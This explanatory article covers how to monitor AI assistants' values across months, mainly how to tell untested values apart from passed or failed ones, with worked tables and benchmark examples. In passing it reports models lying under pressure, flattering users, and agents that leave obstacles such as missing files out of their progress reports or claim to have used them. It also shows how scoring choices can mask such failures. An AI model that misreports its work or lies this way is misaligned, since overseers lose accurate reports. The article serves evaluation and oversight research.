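# Telling untested values apart from failed values when tracking AI behavior over time

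## What it means for a value to go untested

Companies that run AI assistants, and some outside researchers, monitor how the assistants behave after public release. They usually collect conversations, score them against a list of values, and compare the scores across months or versions of the system. A value here is a standard that the system should uphold, such as honesty, harmlessness or respect for the user's autonomy. The list often comes from the developer. Anthropic, for example, publishes a document it calls a constitution, which explains the values it would like its Claude models to embody and the reasons for them.

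Most conversations don't involve most of these values. When someone asks the assistant to scale a recipe from four servings to six, it has no real opportunity to respect or violate their autonomy. But the score sheet still has a column for autonomy, and any score entered there counts toward the monthly figure. A month full of recipe requests would therefore look like misconduct if each were scored zero, or like exemplary behavior if each were given full marks.

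### How a monitoring pipeline works

A monitoring pipeline is a fixed series of steps that turns raw conversations into a few figures per period. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran one on 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. They looked for conversations with the potential to disempower users, meaning those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. This subject is closely related to autonomy.

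A small model first screened out conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work. A stronger model then acted as the judge (the person or language model that reads an interaction and gives the verdict) and rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. The judge found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. This is probably a slight undercount, because in a separate check the screen kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have kept.

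The team also looked for a trend over time. The company stores ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so they applied the same ratings to conversations that users had submitted with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They found that moderate and severe cases became more common.

Many pipelines are cruder and have no screen. The judge scores every conversation on every value, so it has to score the recipe conversation even on values that conversation didn't test. Someone then averages the scores by month.

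*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined 700,000 Claude.ai conversations and kept the 308,210 (44%) that were subjective enough for values to shape the answer. It identified 3,307 distinct values in the assistant's replies to these, but three quarters of the values each appeared less than 0.04% of the time, or less than once in 2,500. These counts are only a rough guide to how often a situation called for a value, because they record what the assistant displayed. For example, an assistant that bluffs an answer displays no honesty, even though the question called for it. Still, anyone who samples 1,000 conversations a month and scores them against a long list of values should expect many of those values not to appear in a given month.

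### Occasions, passes and failures

A value is untested in an interaction if the situation doesn't call for it, so the system has no chance to uphold it or fail it. An interaction that does call for the value is an occasion for it, and the verdict is a pass if the system upholds the value and a fail if it doesn't.

Honesty is tested when, for example, a user asks for a summary of an attached report but the file does not open. The assistant passes if it admits that it has not read the report, and fails if it guesses from the file name and writes a confident summary.

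A request for help secretly reading a partner's messages tests an assistant's harmlessness. The assistant passes if it declines to help with the spying, perhaps offering to talk about the suspicion behind it, and fails if it explains how to install hidden tracking software.

Autonomy is harder to picture because nothing has to go visibly wrong. A user has a job offer in another city and a father who is growing frail, and asks what to do. The assistant passes if it explains the consequences of each choice, asks what matters most to the user, and leaves the decision to them. It fails if it says that career comes first at this age and drafts an acceptance letter. Sharma and colleagues use a similar standard. They rate distorted value judgments as "none" when an assistant helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgment.

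Now a fourth user pastes in a table of quarterly sales and asks for the rows in alphabetical order. The assistant sorts them correctly, which shows that it can sort tables, but the conversation is not an occasion for any of the three values. Nothing in the request gave the assistant a reason to deceive the user or made candor difficult. The assistant could have inserted a false figure, but if that possibility made the task a test of honesty, every sentence anyone writes would be one too, and the word "occasion" would no longer distinguish one conversation from another.

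A conversation can be an occasion for one value and not for another. The conversation about the job offer tests autonomy but leaves harmlessness untested. A conversation in which a user describes vague symptoms and asks the assistant to confirm a rare disease may well test both honesty and harmlessness. So one conversation can yield a pass on one value, a fail on another and no evidence on a third.

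When a value goes untested, the AI's behavior is no evidence about how well the AI upholds it, even if nothing bad happened. Similarly, if nobody goes into the water all day, nobody drowns, but that is no reason to think better or worse of the lifeguard. Published rating scales sometimes give untested and passed values the same rating. In the scale that Sharma and colleagues used for distorted actions, "none" covers both a tested case, where the assistant helps clarify a user's goals while the user stays in charge, and an untested one, where the assistant only does low-stakes or technical tasks.

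*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the distinction a mathematical form. It places each tendency, such as risk aversion, on a scale where zero is neutral, and describes every task by the band of the scale within which a system succeeds at it. If a task requires exact neutrality, the band is [0, 0]. If the tendency makes no difference to the task, the band runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. Both bands have their midpoint at zero, so a single score at the midpoint is not enough to distinguish these opposite cases.

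The team also checked whether the lost information matters in practice. They predicted the success of 27 systems on one set of questions, once from the full bands and once from the midpoints alone. The full bands predicted better in all six comparisons, and five of the differences were statistically significant. The gains were small, at most 0.017 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. On familiar kinds of task from six other benchmarks, the bands had no clear advantage. But the logical point doesn't depend on the size of the gain.

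### Two questions, two denominators

People who ask "how honest is the assistant?" may want to know how often it is dishonest across all conversations, or how it acts on the occasions that call for honesty. The second is measured by the conditional pass rate, which is the number of passes divided by the number of occasions with a verdict, leaving out interactions that did not test the value.

A third quantity ties them together, the occasion rate, which is the share of all interactions that are occasions for the value. When every occasion has a verdict,

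failures per conversation = occasion rate × (1 − conditional pass rate).

Failures per conversation can therefore fall because the assistant acts better, or simply because users have stopped asking the awkward questions.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) has figures for both denominators. Out of roughly 639,000 conversations, a classifier picked out 37,657, about 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. These are a fair stand-in for occasions to be frank. Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them too readily, in 9% of them. That comes to about 3,400 conversations, or 0.5% of the whole sample. (Sycophancy also occurs elsewhere, when someone shows off a poem for instance, so 0.5% is not the full total.)

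The choice of denominator also affected what Anthropic did next. Sycophancy was most frequent in conversations about spirituality, at 38%, with relationships second at 25%. Anthropic aimed its new training at relationships because that topic had the most sycophantic conversations. By the published percentages, relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations and about a third of the sycophantic ones. This choice is sensible if the goal is to reduce the total amount of bad advice, but someone building a meditation app on Claude would have more reason to worry about the 38% rate in spirituality conversations.

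The count per conversation matters to anyone who has to deal with the total harm, such as the service's operator, a regulator, or a crisis line estimating how many referrals to expect. For example, Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would see about 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs. The conditional pass rate matters to engineers who want to know whether a new version acts differently from the old one, and to anyone planning to use the assistant where the mix of requests is different. An assistant that mostly writes software can have a perfect record per conversation and still do badly as a counselor.

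For rare situations, ordinary traffic may provide little evidence on the second question. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about five. OpenAI therefore also runs separate tests on hard cases. In more than 1,000 of these test conversations, its automated graders scored the then-current GPT-5 model as 91% compliant with the behavior the company wants.

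Results from such tests don't carry over directly to ordinary use, because hard cases are not typical occasions. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety-testing document released with the model, GPT-5.5 avoids harassing content on 82.2% of a set of difficult prompts and fails on the other 17.8%. OpenAI estimates in the same document that about 0.056% of ordinary conversation turns would violate the harassment policy, so the failure rate on the difficult prompts is about 300 times higher. Part of the gap arises because most ordinary turns have nothing to do with harassment, and the rest because OpenAI built the difficult set around cases that its existing models were getting wrong. So 82.2% is not the conditional pass rate for ordinary use either, and finding that rate would require counting the ordinary turns that were occasions. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts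 do not represent average traffic, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning.

One of the two kinds of figure can improve while the other gets worse. On sexual content, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the GPT-5.6 Sol model 94.8% on the difficult prompts, slightly above GPT-5.5's 94.4%, but forecasts that violations in ordinary use would rise from 0.05% of turns to 0.07%. Both forecasts started from past conversations with GPT-5.5, so a change in what users were asking cannot explain the rise. This case is weak evidence, because the improvement on difficult prompts is small enough to be noise and the forecast rise passed only a lenient statistical test.

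In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether a type of disallowed content would become more or less common after a new model's release. One used scores on difficult prompts. The other took a representative sample of real conversations and had the new model write the next reply. Among 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the right direction in 7, about what chance would give, and the replayed conversations did so in 12. The team still considers difficult prompts crucial for finding out what a model does in rare and severe situations.

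### Three months of one assistant

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 conversations a month, and a judge searches them for occasions that test the assistant's honesty. Suppose also that the judge makes no mistakes and reaches a verdict on every occasion.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Honesty untested | 900 | 960 | 960 |
| Honesty occasions | 100 | 40 | 40 |
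| Passes | 90 | 36 | 28 |
| Fails | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| Conditional pass rate | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Fails per 1,000 conversations | 10 | 4 | 12 |

Dishonest replies fell from 10 in the first month to 4 in the second. Users did encounter less dishonesty, and an operator who counts complaints would be right to notice. But the assistant acted no better when honesty was called for, passing 90% of the time in both months. Instead, the occasion rate dropped from 10% to 4%, perhaps because a batch of new customers mostly wanted tables sorted.

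In the third month, the mix of requests stayed the same, but the assistant failed 30% of its honesty occasions, up from 10%. Failures per 1,000 conversations were only slightly higher than in the first month, 12 compared with 10, because the drop in honesty occasions since then hid most of the decline in conduct.

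## Deciding whether an interaction tested the value

The three-month example started with a known number of honesty occasions. In a real pipeline, the judge has to find them, and every mistake changes the denominator of the conditional pass rate. Missing an occasion removes a pass or a failure from the record, while counting a conversation that didn't test honesty usually adds an easy pass.

### Triggers and requirements

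The rule "The assistant should be honest" is hard for a judge to apply to a recipe request. A rule is easier to apply when it has a trigger, which describes a situation, and a requirement, which describes what the system must do in that situation.

| Value | Trigger | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | A file that the task depends on does not open | Tell the user |
| Honesty | The user asks whether they are talking to a person | Disclose that it is an AI |
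| Harmlessness | The user wants help watching someone in secret | Decline to help with the watching |
| Autonomy | The user asks for advice on a personal decision | Explain the options and leave the choice to the user |

Most values need several such rules, and a conversation is an occasion for the value if at least one of the triggers occurs.

The judge then works in two passes. First it reads the conversation with the system's reply hidden and decides which triggers have occurred. If none of a value's triggers has occurred, the judge codes that value "not applicable". Otherwise it reads the reply and compares it with the requirement. When the judge is a language model, hiding the reply only requires making the first pass a separate call that omits it.

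The pass rate depends heavily on how broadly the trigger is defined. Suppose 40 conversations a month make honesty difficult, and the assistant passes 36 of them, or 90%. A looser trigger, such as "the user asks a factual question", might add 160 easy conversations that the assistant always passes. The rate would then be 196 out of 200, or 98%, for the same behavior. A very narrow trigger leaves real failures out of the count. No single width is correct, but evaluators should write the trigger down before anyone sees the results.

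In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) recommend that whoever writes a test case for medical AI list in advance which parts of the rubric the prompt can elicit. Resistance to sycophancy, for example, is "not applicable" unless the prompt contains a misleading suggestion or some pushback. Assessors should give a reason each time they use the "not applicable" code. If the team changes a scoring rule after looking at some outputs, it should keep the old ratings and reassess every response the change affects. The rubric is still a proposal, and nobody has tested whether assessors who use it agree with one another.

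The same rubric limits assessors to the evidence that the system had when it replied. For example, a user might ask about the usual dose of a sleeping pill and mention three messages later that the pill is for a child. The first reply may have turned out badly, but it did not test whether the system protects children, because nothing in the conversation had yet suggested that a child was involved.

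### Why the reply must not decide

Some failures are omissions. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

A reply of this kind looks like an ordinary progress report. A judge who starts from the reply finds no false statement and no mention of a problem, and may well conclude that honesty never came up. The failure then becomes its own excuse. Here is what that could do to a comparison of two versions of an agent, each with 40 tasks in which a needed file is missing:

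| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user about the missing file | 36 | 24 |
| Leaves it out | 2 | 14 |
| Claims to have used the file | 2 | 2 |
| Pass rate if silence is a failure | 90% | 60% |
| Pass rate if silence is "not applicable" | 95% | 92% |
| Pass rate if silence is a pass | 95% | 95% |

The newer version is far worse, but the decline almost disappears under the second scoring and disappears under the third. A judge who first checks the log of the agent's work for the missing file finds 40 occasions for both versions. Jiang and colleagues address the same danger with a rule that a part of the rubric that applies to a case does not become "not applicable" because the response omits it.

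Refusals can mislead a judge in the other direction. If the assistant refuses a harmless request, such as how to kill a frozen process on a computer, a judge who reads the refusal first may infer that the request was dangerous and record a pass for harmlessness. Suppose that in one month the assistant handles 18 of 20 dangerous requests well and wrongly refuses 30 harmless ones. The correct pass rate is 90%, but counting the 30 wrong refusals as passes raises it to 96%, and more of them would raise it further.

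Hiding the reply can make assessors miss a failure that nothing in the conversation prompted, such as an invented sales figure. Jiang and colleagues allow for this in their section on causal reasoning, which does not apply if the task calls for no causal claim and the response makes none. Assessors therefore still score an unsupported causal claim that nobody requested.

A monitor should record such failures too, but counting them as occasions would distort the pass rate, because these conversations would be counted only when something went wrong. In the second month of the earlier example, the assistant passed 36 of 40 honesty occasions. If it also invented figures in three of the other 960 conversations, adding those three would lower the rate from 90% to 84% (36 of 43), while the 957 conversations without failures would be left out. It is better to list unprompted failures separately and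 add them only to the failures per 1,000 conversations, which would rise from 4 to 7.

### Rules that hold because nobody asked

The rule "If a user asks whether you are an AI, disclose it" is a conditional, and in logic a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. The rule therefore holds in every conversation where nobody asks, which logicians call vacuous truth. An assistant that would claim to be human whenever asked would still comply with the rule during a month of recipe requests if no user asked.

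Engineers who verify computer chips ran into the same problem with model checkers, programs that test whether a design obeys a given rule in every possible run. A rule such as "every request gets an acknowledgment" passes vacuously if a design mistake prevents any request from being made. Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (2001), in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking*, reported that typically about 20% of rules passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design. In their experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the rule or the assumptions about the chip's surroundings.

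They detect vacuous passes by replacing part of the rule with something as hard as possible to satisfy and running the check again. If "gets an acknowledgment" becomes "gets the impossible", the new rule can hold only if no request ever occurs. So if the new rule also passes, the original pass was vacuous. If it fails, the model checker produces a run that contains a request. Since the original rule held in every run, the request in this run gets its acknowledgment, which gives the engineers a concrete example of the rule being satisfied.

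Someone who monitors an assistant can borrow the test by replacing each rule's requirement with an impossible one and rescoring the month. Any rule that still scores 100% was never triggered. Counting triggers gives the same answer with less work, and it also helps to keep a transcript of at least one real pass for each rule. In a chip, a vacuous pass (one where nothing triggered the rule) suggests a mistake, but in ordinary conversations it is normal, and the right code is "not applicable".

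Questions about whether a chatbot is human are common enough that AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has built a benchmark called RealityTest to study how people deal with this uncertainty and how models respond. But counting only these questions as tests of whether a model discloses that it is an AI may be too narrow. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of harmful social behavior in chatbots, also requires disclosure when users show signs of treating the model as a real person. A lonely user who invites the assistant to dinner therefore tests the value without asking whether it is human. Across 26 models, replies broke this requirement in 63% of the checks for it, one of the two highest rates in the benchmark. A monitor that counted only direct questions would have coded many such conversations as untested.

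### Neutral demand and no demand

When the right reply is bland, a pass can look just like an untested case. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use bands to distinguish the two, calling [0, 0] a "neutral demand" and the unlimited band "no demand".

A request for an even-handed summary of a ballot measure tests whether an AI is politically neutral, because a tilt toward either side would spoil the summary. A question about when the polls close doesn't test this, since a partisan of either side would give the same answer. Both replies may be free of political leaning, so a reader has to look at the requests to see that only the first reply was tested for it.

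Some interactions also test a value more strictly than others. In an example from the same team, a system with a preference for red or blue has to choose the pot that holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can favor red quite strongly and still choose correctly, so a correct choice is weaker evidence that it has no bias toward red. Similarly, summarizing a bitterly contested measure is a stricter test of even-handedness than summarizing one that almost everyone supports, and a trigger can be worded to select the contested measures.

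### When silence is a failure

An assistant that leaves something out has not always failed. *Beyond Omission* (Roy, 2026) compared three models' answers to 157 practical tasks in English, Bengali and a mixture of the two. Before any model ran, each task had a list of the information a good answer must contain. Of the 743 items listed, 348 were critical, meaning that omitting any one of them could by itself defeat the task or create a serious risk.

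Roy scores silence according to the type of requirement. If the answer must include something, such as advice to disconnect an infected computer, an answer that leaves it out fails. If the answer must avoid something, such as recommending that the user open the infected files, it can pass without mentioning the subject. If the requirement is a conditional safeguard, such as "back up the data before any step that could erase it", an answer passes if it takes a protected or reversible route.

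The third type is hard to handle with the trigger method because the reply seems to decide whether the trigger occurs. If the assistant recommends no risky step, there is nothing to warn about. The solution is to base the trigger on the user's situation, such as "the user's data is at risk", which can be settled in advance. The requirement then becomes "warn the user or choose a safe route", so an assistant that avoids the risky step passes instead of being marked "not applicable".

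Leaving these types implicit causes errors. The first version of Roy's automated judge disagreed with the human reference on 5 of 30 safety checks, partly because it treated omitted safeguards as unsafe instructions and because its input did not state which constraints were prohibitions.

A response can mention the subject and still fail. One task concerns a user whose files suddenly have unfamiliar extensions and won't open. Qwen3.5-9B's Bengali answer left out the advice to disconnect the computer. It also recommended restoring the system to an earlier date, which can destroy evidence the user should preserve. A count of omissions would catch only the first mistake. The model fell short on 35 critical items in English and 67 in Bengali, but only 5 of the additional 32 were outright omissions.

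### Finding occasions through other models' failures

A team can use existing models' failures to find situations that test a value, instead of writing every trigger by hand. For EUDAIMONIA, Huang and colleagues searched WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They looked in casual English conversations for opening messages where ChatGPT's reply had broken one of their design requirements, such as the ban on unsolicited flattery.

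A message that led ChatGPT to flatter might lead another model to claim human feelings, so the team relabeled the messages. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 answered each one, and every requirement that at least one of them broke became a check for that message. With rewritten messages added, the benchmark has 969 messages and 3,147 checks, about three per message.

Replies determine here what counts as an occasion to test the value, but most of them come from systems other than the one under test, so a new model can't avoid a check by keeping quiet. GPT-4o is a partial exception because it is also one of the 26 models the team evaluated. Some of its checks exist because it failed them earlier, which biases the comparison against it.

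The method also misses occasions. A message that all three models handle well yields no check, so the results describe situations where models fail rather than typical ones. The benchmark also has no check for a newer model's failure if none of the three failed in that way. The team originally included a requirement that a model should not suggest new communication channels unasked, but dropped it because the search found no violations, so the benchmark leaves it untested. For a monitor, the method is most sensibly used as a supplement, by running a few other systems on a sample of the month's messages and seeing whether their failures reveal triggers that the written list lacks.

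### Evasions and missing beliefs

Suppose a user asks whether a product has a known defect, and the assistant replies with two paragraphs about the company's commitment to quality. The trigger has occurred, so "not applicable" would be the wrong label. The reply passes if the requirement is "do not state anything you believe to be false" but fails if it is "tell the user about known defects".

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test honesty under pressure by putting models in situations that reward a false statement, such as acting as spokesperson for a politician who has committed fraud. To find out what a model believes, they ask it for the same fact three times in separate conversations without pressure, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. They count a statement under pressure as a lie if it contradicts this belief, and as an evasion if it avoids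 a clear answer. If the model's answers without pressure are inconsistent or show no knowledge, they classify it as having "no belief".

The honesty score is 100% minus the percentage of lies among all cases. Evasions and cases of no belief therefore stay in the denominator and help the score just as much as honest answers do. The published percentages for two models show the effect:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 1B |
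|---|---|---|
| Honest | 47.6% | 13.9% |
| Lie | 26.6% | 13.1% |
| Evasion or no belief | 25.8% | 73.0% |
| MASK honesty score | 73.4% | 86.9% |
| Honest share of honest answers and lies | 64% | 51% |

The Llama model is tiny and has little knowledge. It has the lowest lying rate in the published results, and so the best honesty score. But when it took a clear position on something it had a belief about, it lied almost half the time, more often than Claude.

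Neither of the last two rows is quite what a monitor needs, because evasions differ from missing beliefs. The benchmark defines a lie as contradicting one's own belief, so a case where the model has no belief is untested, but an evasive model did have the opportunity to lie. Ren and colleagues also report a score that excludes only the cases without a belief. On that score, models trained with more computing power still tend to be less honest, though the correlation is weaker than with the main score. Neither score measures lies of omission, so the benchmark can't be used to tell whether an evasion was harmless discretion or a way of misleading someone.

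Whether a question tests a model's honesty can depend on what the model believes as well as on the situation. The same question can test honesty in a model that knows the answer but not in one that doesn't. MASK handles this well by establishing the model's belief through separate neutral questions, so the reply under pressure still doesn't affect whether the question counts as a test. However, a different set of questions then counts for each model, which makes the pass rates harder to compare.

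Even when the definitions are settled, the software can use the wrong denominator. Inspect Evals' *MASK*, the UK AI Security Institute's version of the benchmark, has a tolerant setting, in which a belief still counts despite an occasional unclear answer, and a strict one, in which a single unclear answer disqualifies the case. Until a correction in April 2026, the denominator of its standard accuracy score included cases in which nobody had asked the model for its belief. In 274 of the 1,000 public cases, the prompt itself supplies the facts, so there is no belief question. A model that was right in 80% of the other 726 would have scored only 58%.

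### Occasions that arise midway

A conversation can begin with a spreadsheet and reach a question of honesty at the sixth message, so the judge should apply the triggers at every turn, with later turns hidden. The judge must also see the system's earlier replies and any tool output, because either can contain what makes the current turn a test. For example, one group of MASK cases tests whether a model stands by a falsehood it has already told. With a coding agent, the sign of a missing file is often an error message that the user never sees.

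Huang and colleagues built a second set of 229 conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply broke no requirements but a later one did. Someone who judged only the opening exchange would have missed the violation in every conversation. Grok 4.7, the model with the fewest violations, failed 20.1% of the checks in these conversations, compared with 13.8% on opening messages.

Part of that increase comes from how failures are counted, because one bad reply among several is enough to fail a check. If an assistant fails 5% of the time at each turn, independently, it fails at least once in 23% of five-turn conversations. A monitor can count each turn as an occasion or count the whole conversation once, but switching between the two would look like a change in conduct. Systems that end difficult conversations early are also tested on fewer occasions, which is a separate source of bias.

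### Two values in conflict

An employee asks the company's assistant whether their job is about to be cut, and the assistant can see a confidential plan that includes the answer. The triggers for honesty and confidentiality have both occurred. If a judge gives a pass on whichever value the assistant chose and marks the other "not applicable", the reply again determines which value counts as tested, and an assistant that always sacrificed honesty would keep a perfect honesty score.

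When confidentiality and honesty conflict, it is better to decide what each requires before anyone reads a reply. If confidentiality takes priority, honesty can still require the assistant to say nothing false and to admit that there are matters it can't discuss. "I can't discuss staffing plans" then passes on both values, while "There are no plans to cut jobs" keeps the planned cuts secret but fails on honesty. Marking the conversation as a conflict also lets the monitor check later whether failures are more common in such cases.

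Workplace tests routinely involve several values at once. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) used workplace scenarios tagged with the relevant values from a list of 21, and their judge considered only the tagged values. Without special prompting or steering, three small models complied in 87–88% of the individual verdicts but satisfied every tagged value in only 61–64% of the scenarios. A monitor who recorded one overall verdict per conversation would see only the lower figure and would not know which value had failed.

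The judge in that study could also answer "unclear/not addressed", which counted against the model as much as a violation. This is reasonable when a value requires the reply to include something, but for confidentiality it could penalize a reply that correctly didn't mention the secret. The judge therefore needs instructions that identify which values are prohibitions, and "unclear" and "not addressed" need separate codes.

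## Coding the verdict and checking the judge

A conversation may get neither a pass nor a fail for three reasons: nothing in it tested the value, the value came up but the evidence doesn't settle how the assistant did, or the judge broke down. Each reason calls for a different response, so a score sheet needs five codes, which are pass, fail, and one for each of these reasons.

| Code | What happened | Responsible | What the pipeline does next |
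|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | The value came up and the assistant upheld it | The assistant | Counts it in the conditional pass rate |
| Fail | The value came up and the assistant did not uphold it | The assistant | Counts it in the rate and keeps the transcript for engineers |
| Not applicable | No trigger occurred | The user's situation | Leaves it out of the pass rate but keeps it in the total for the occasion rate |
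| Indeterminate | The value came up, but the evidence doesn't settle the verdict | The evidence | Sends it to a second judge or a person, and reports whatever stays unsettled |
| Unscored | The judge or its software gave no usable verdict | The measuring instrument | Runs the judge again on the same conversation |

The request to summarize an attached report leads to a pass or a fail when the file doesn't open, but it can also produce the other three codes. If the file opens normally and nothing else makes honesty difficult, the code is "not applicable". If the file doesn't open and the log is missing the second half of the reply, where the assistant could have admitted the problem, the code is "indeterminate". If the judge writes commentary without a verdict, the code is "unscored".

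Sometimes the log doesn't show whether the file opened. Coding the case "indeterminate" would count an occasion that may never have happened, so it is safer to code it "unscored" and note that the log needs repair.

Suppose a month of 1,000 conversations yields 36 passes, 4 fails, 10 indeterminate, 20 unscored and 930 not applicable. The conditional pass rate is 36 out of 40, or 90%. Counting the indeterminate and unscored conversations as fails would lower the rate to 51%, while counting everything except a fail as a pass would raise it to 99.6%.

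### How Inspect records a result

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built Inspect, software for running AI evaluations. In Inspect, code called a scorer grades each test case, or sample. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* describes three ways a scorer can record the result. It can return a verdict, which counts toward the average. It can raise an error if something breaks, such as the connection to the judge model. Or it can return `Score.unscored()` if grading finished without a verdict, for example because the judge's output contained no readable grade. Inspect stores this last result as NaN ("not a number") and leaves it out of averages.

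The policy works through an example with four samples:

| Sample | What happened | Stored value | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The answer was correct | 1.0 | Yes |
| 2 | The answer was incorrect | 0.0 | Yes |
| 3 | Scoring crashed | No score, only an error | No |
| 4 | The judge's verdict was unreadable | NaN | No |

The accuracy is 1 out of 2, or 0.5. The log lists two scored samples and one unscored sample, and records the error separately. If samples 3 and 4 had counted as wrong, the accuracy would have been 0.25, even though the model gave only one wrong answer. An optional setting also grades unfinished work if the crash happens while the model is still working. With that setting on, the accuracy becomes 1 out of 3 if the unfinished work in sample 3 is incorrect.

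Inspect's standard scorers mark an answer incorrect if the tested model ignores the required format, but they leave the sample unscored if the judge's verdict is unreadable. A separate "reason" field can record the cause, such as `refusal` for the tested model or `grader_failed` for the judge.

Inspect doesn't automatically rerun the judge after an unreadable verdict. Its retry setting for crashes can rerun the whole sample, including the tested model's reply. Someone who monitors real conversations should rerun only the judge, since a new reply would change the conversation being judged.

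### Where labels turn into zeros

Some of Inspect's defaults suit exams better than a record of values. The label NOANSWER is for replies with nothing to grade, such as blanks or refusals, and it counts as 0.0 in the average. That is fair on a math test. But when a user asks for help installing hidden tracking software, refusing is a pass for harmlessness, and a scorer that labeled the refusal NOANSWER would record it as a failure.

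According to UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, the default conversion also turns any word it doesn't recognize, including "pass", into 0.0. A monitor who stored the five codes as plain words and kept the default settings would therefore see a pass rate of zero, with every untested conversation counted as a failure.

The closest option to "not applicable" is for the scorer to return `None`, which means the sample is outside its scope. For example, a scorer that tests code can return `None` for the essay questions in a mixed set. But `None` leaves no entry and doesn't add to the unscored count, so the monitor has to count untested conversations another way to get the occasion rate.

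If a single scorer grades honesty, harmlessness and autonomy together, `None` has a different effect. UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* explains that a `None` for one value counts as unscored for that value. A month of recipe requests would then look like a month of repeated judge failures.

A monitor can avoid these problems by storing the first four codes as labels and keeping NaN for unscored conversations. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes `frequency()`, which counts how often each label occurs, and `categorical()`, which also lists labels with a count of zero. The monitor can then calculate the pass rate from these counts.

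### What averaging repeated runs hides

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so evaluators often run a sample several times. By default, Inspect averages those runs into one score per sample before calculating anything else. If one run is correct and another is unscored, the sample's average is 1.0, and the summary lists one scored sample and no unscored ones.

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 samples three times each, and for 40 of those samples the judge gives no verdict on two of the three runs. Verdicts are then missing for 80 of the 300 runs, but the summary still lists 100 scored samples and none unscored. The missing verdicts show up only in the records of the individual runs.

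Averaging also erases labels. Two runs of a sample average 0.5 if one was correct and one incorrect, if both were partly correct, or if one was correct and the other a refusal labeled NOANSWER. Inspect can instead keep the score that more than half of the runs share, but then a tie becomes unscored. If the judge passes a reply once and fails it once, it has returned two verdicts, so "indeterminate" describes the result better than "unscored". The monitor should keep the code from every run and count the unscored runs before averaging.

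### When the judge can't tell

*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models help professionals such as notaries and psychologists break their profession's code of ethics. For each reply, a judge decides whether the model did what the user asked, whether the content conflicts with a particular clause of the code, and whether the model refused or warned. If the judge answers "unclear" to any of these questions, the result is "unresolved". The team treats unresolved results as failures of the instrument. It excludes them from the rate used to rank the models and publishes their share alongside that rate.

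The clinical rubric by Jiang and colleagues is stricter. An assessor who can't judge an item must record it as indeterminate and give a reason. The item gets no number, but the assessor can't treat it as not applicable, and the report must state how often this happened and why. If any applicable part of a domain, such as diagnostic reasoning, is indeterminate, the assessor also withholds that domain's total and any overall score for the response.

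The clinical rubric has the advantage of recording a reason. TenetBench's "unresolved" label covers both replies that were cut short and cases that confused the judge, although the first call for a better log and the second for a better judge. Withholding the total makes sense for a single medical case, where the part nobody could judge may be the dangerous one, but a monitor with thousands of conversations a month would almost never publish anything under that rule. It is more practical to publish the pass rate with the range that the indeterminate cases allow. With 36 passes, 4 fails and 10 indeterminate cases, the pass rate is 90% excluding the indeterminate cases, but it would be 72% if all ten were fails and 92% if all were passes.

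Test environments can break down too. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the language models inside telephone agents, with another model playing the caller. It dropped 8 to 19 of each model's 490 calls instead of scoring them as zero, mostly because the simulated caller kept misbehaving. Jiang and colleagues similarly record a simulator error, not a model failure, when the model asks a proper question and the simulated patient wrongly withholds the answer.

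A judge may also have a code for uncertainty and never use it. In TenetBench, the judge never answered "unclear" on the 3,906 replies to requests that conflicted with a code of ethics. Its instructions required "unclear" whenever a reply was cut short and the judge had found something absent, because the missing part could have contained it. A later audit found that 126 of all 9,450 replies were cut off, and that the judge had marked something absent in 123 of them. For one small model, applying the rule afterwards raised the unresolved share from zero to 9%, above the benchmark's limit of 5%. So a count of zero "unclear" verdicts may only mean that the judge always guesses instead of using the code. Ordinary software can detect cut-off replies, so it is safer to let the software assign the code in those cases.

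### When one rule gets two verdicts

Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, studied judges that choose among "met", "violated" and "not applicable". They took 12 rules for counselors in emotional support conversations and worded each in four ways. One rule concerns ending with a summary:

- Affirmative: the counselor summarizes the conversation in the final turn.
- Negated: the counselor doesn't finish the final turn without summarizing.
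- Conditional: if the client hasn't declined a summary, the counselor gives one.
- Exception: the counselor gives a summary, but this does not apply if the client has declined one.

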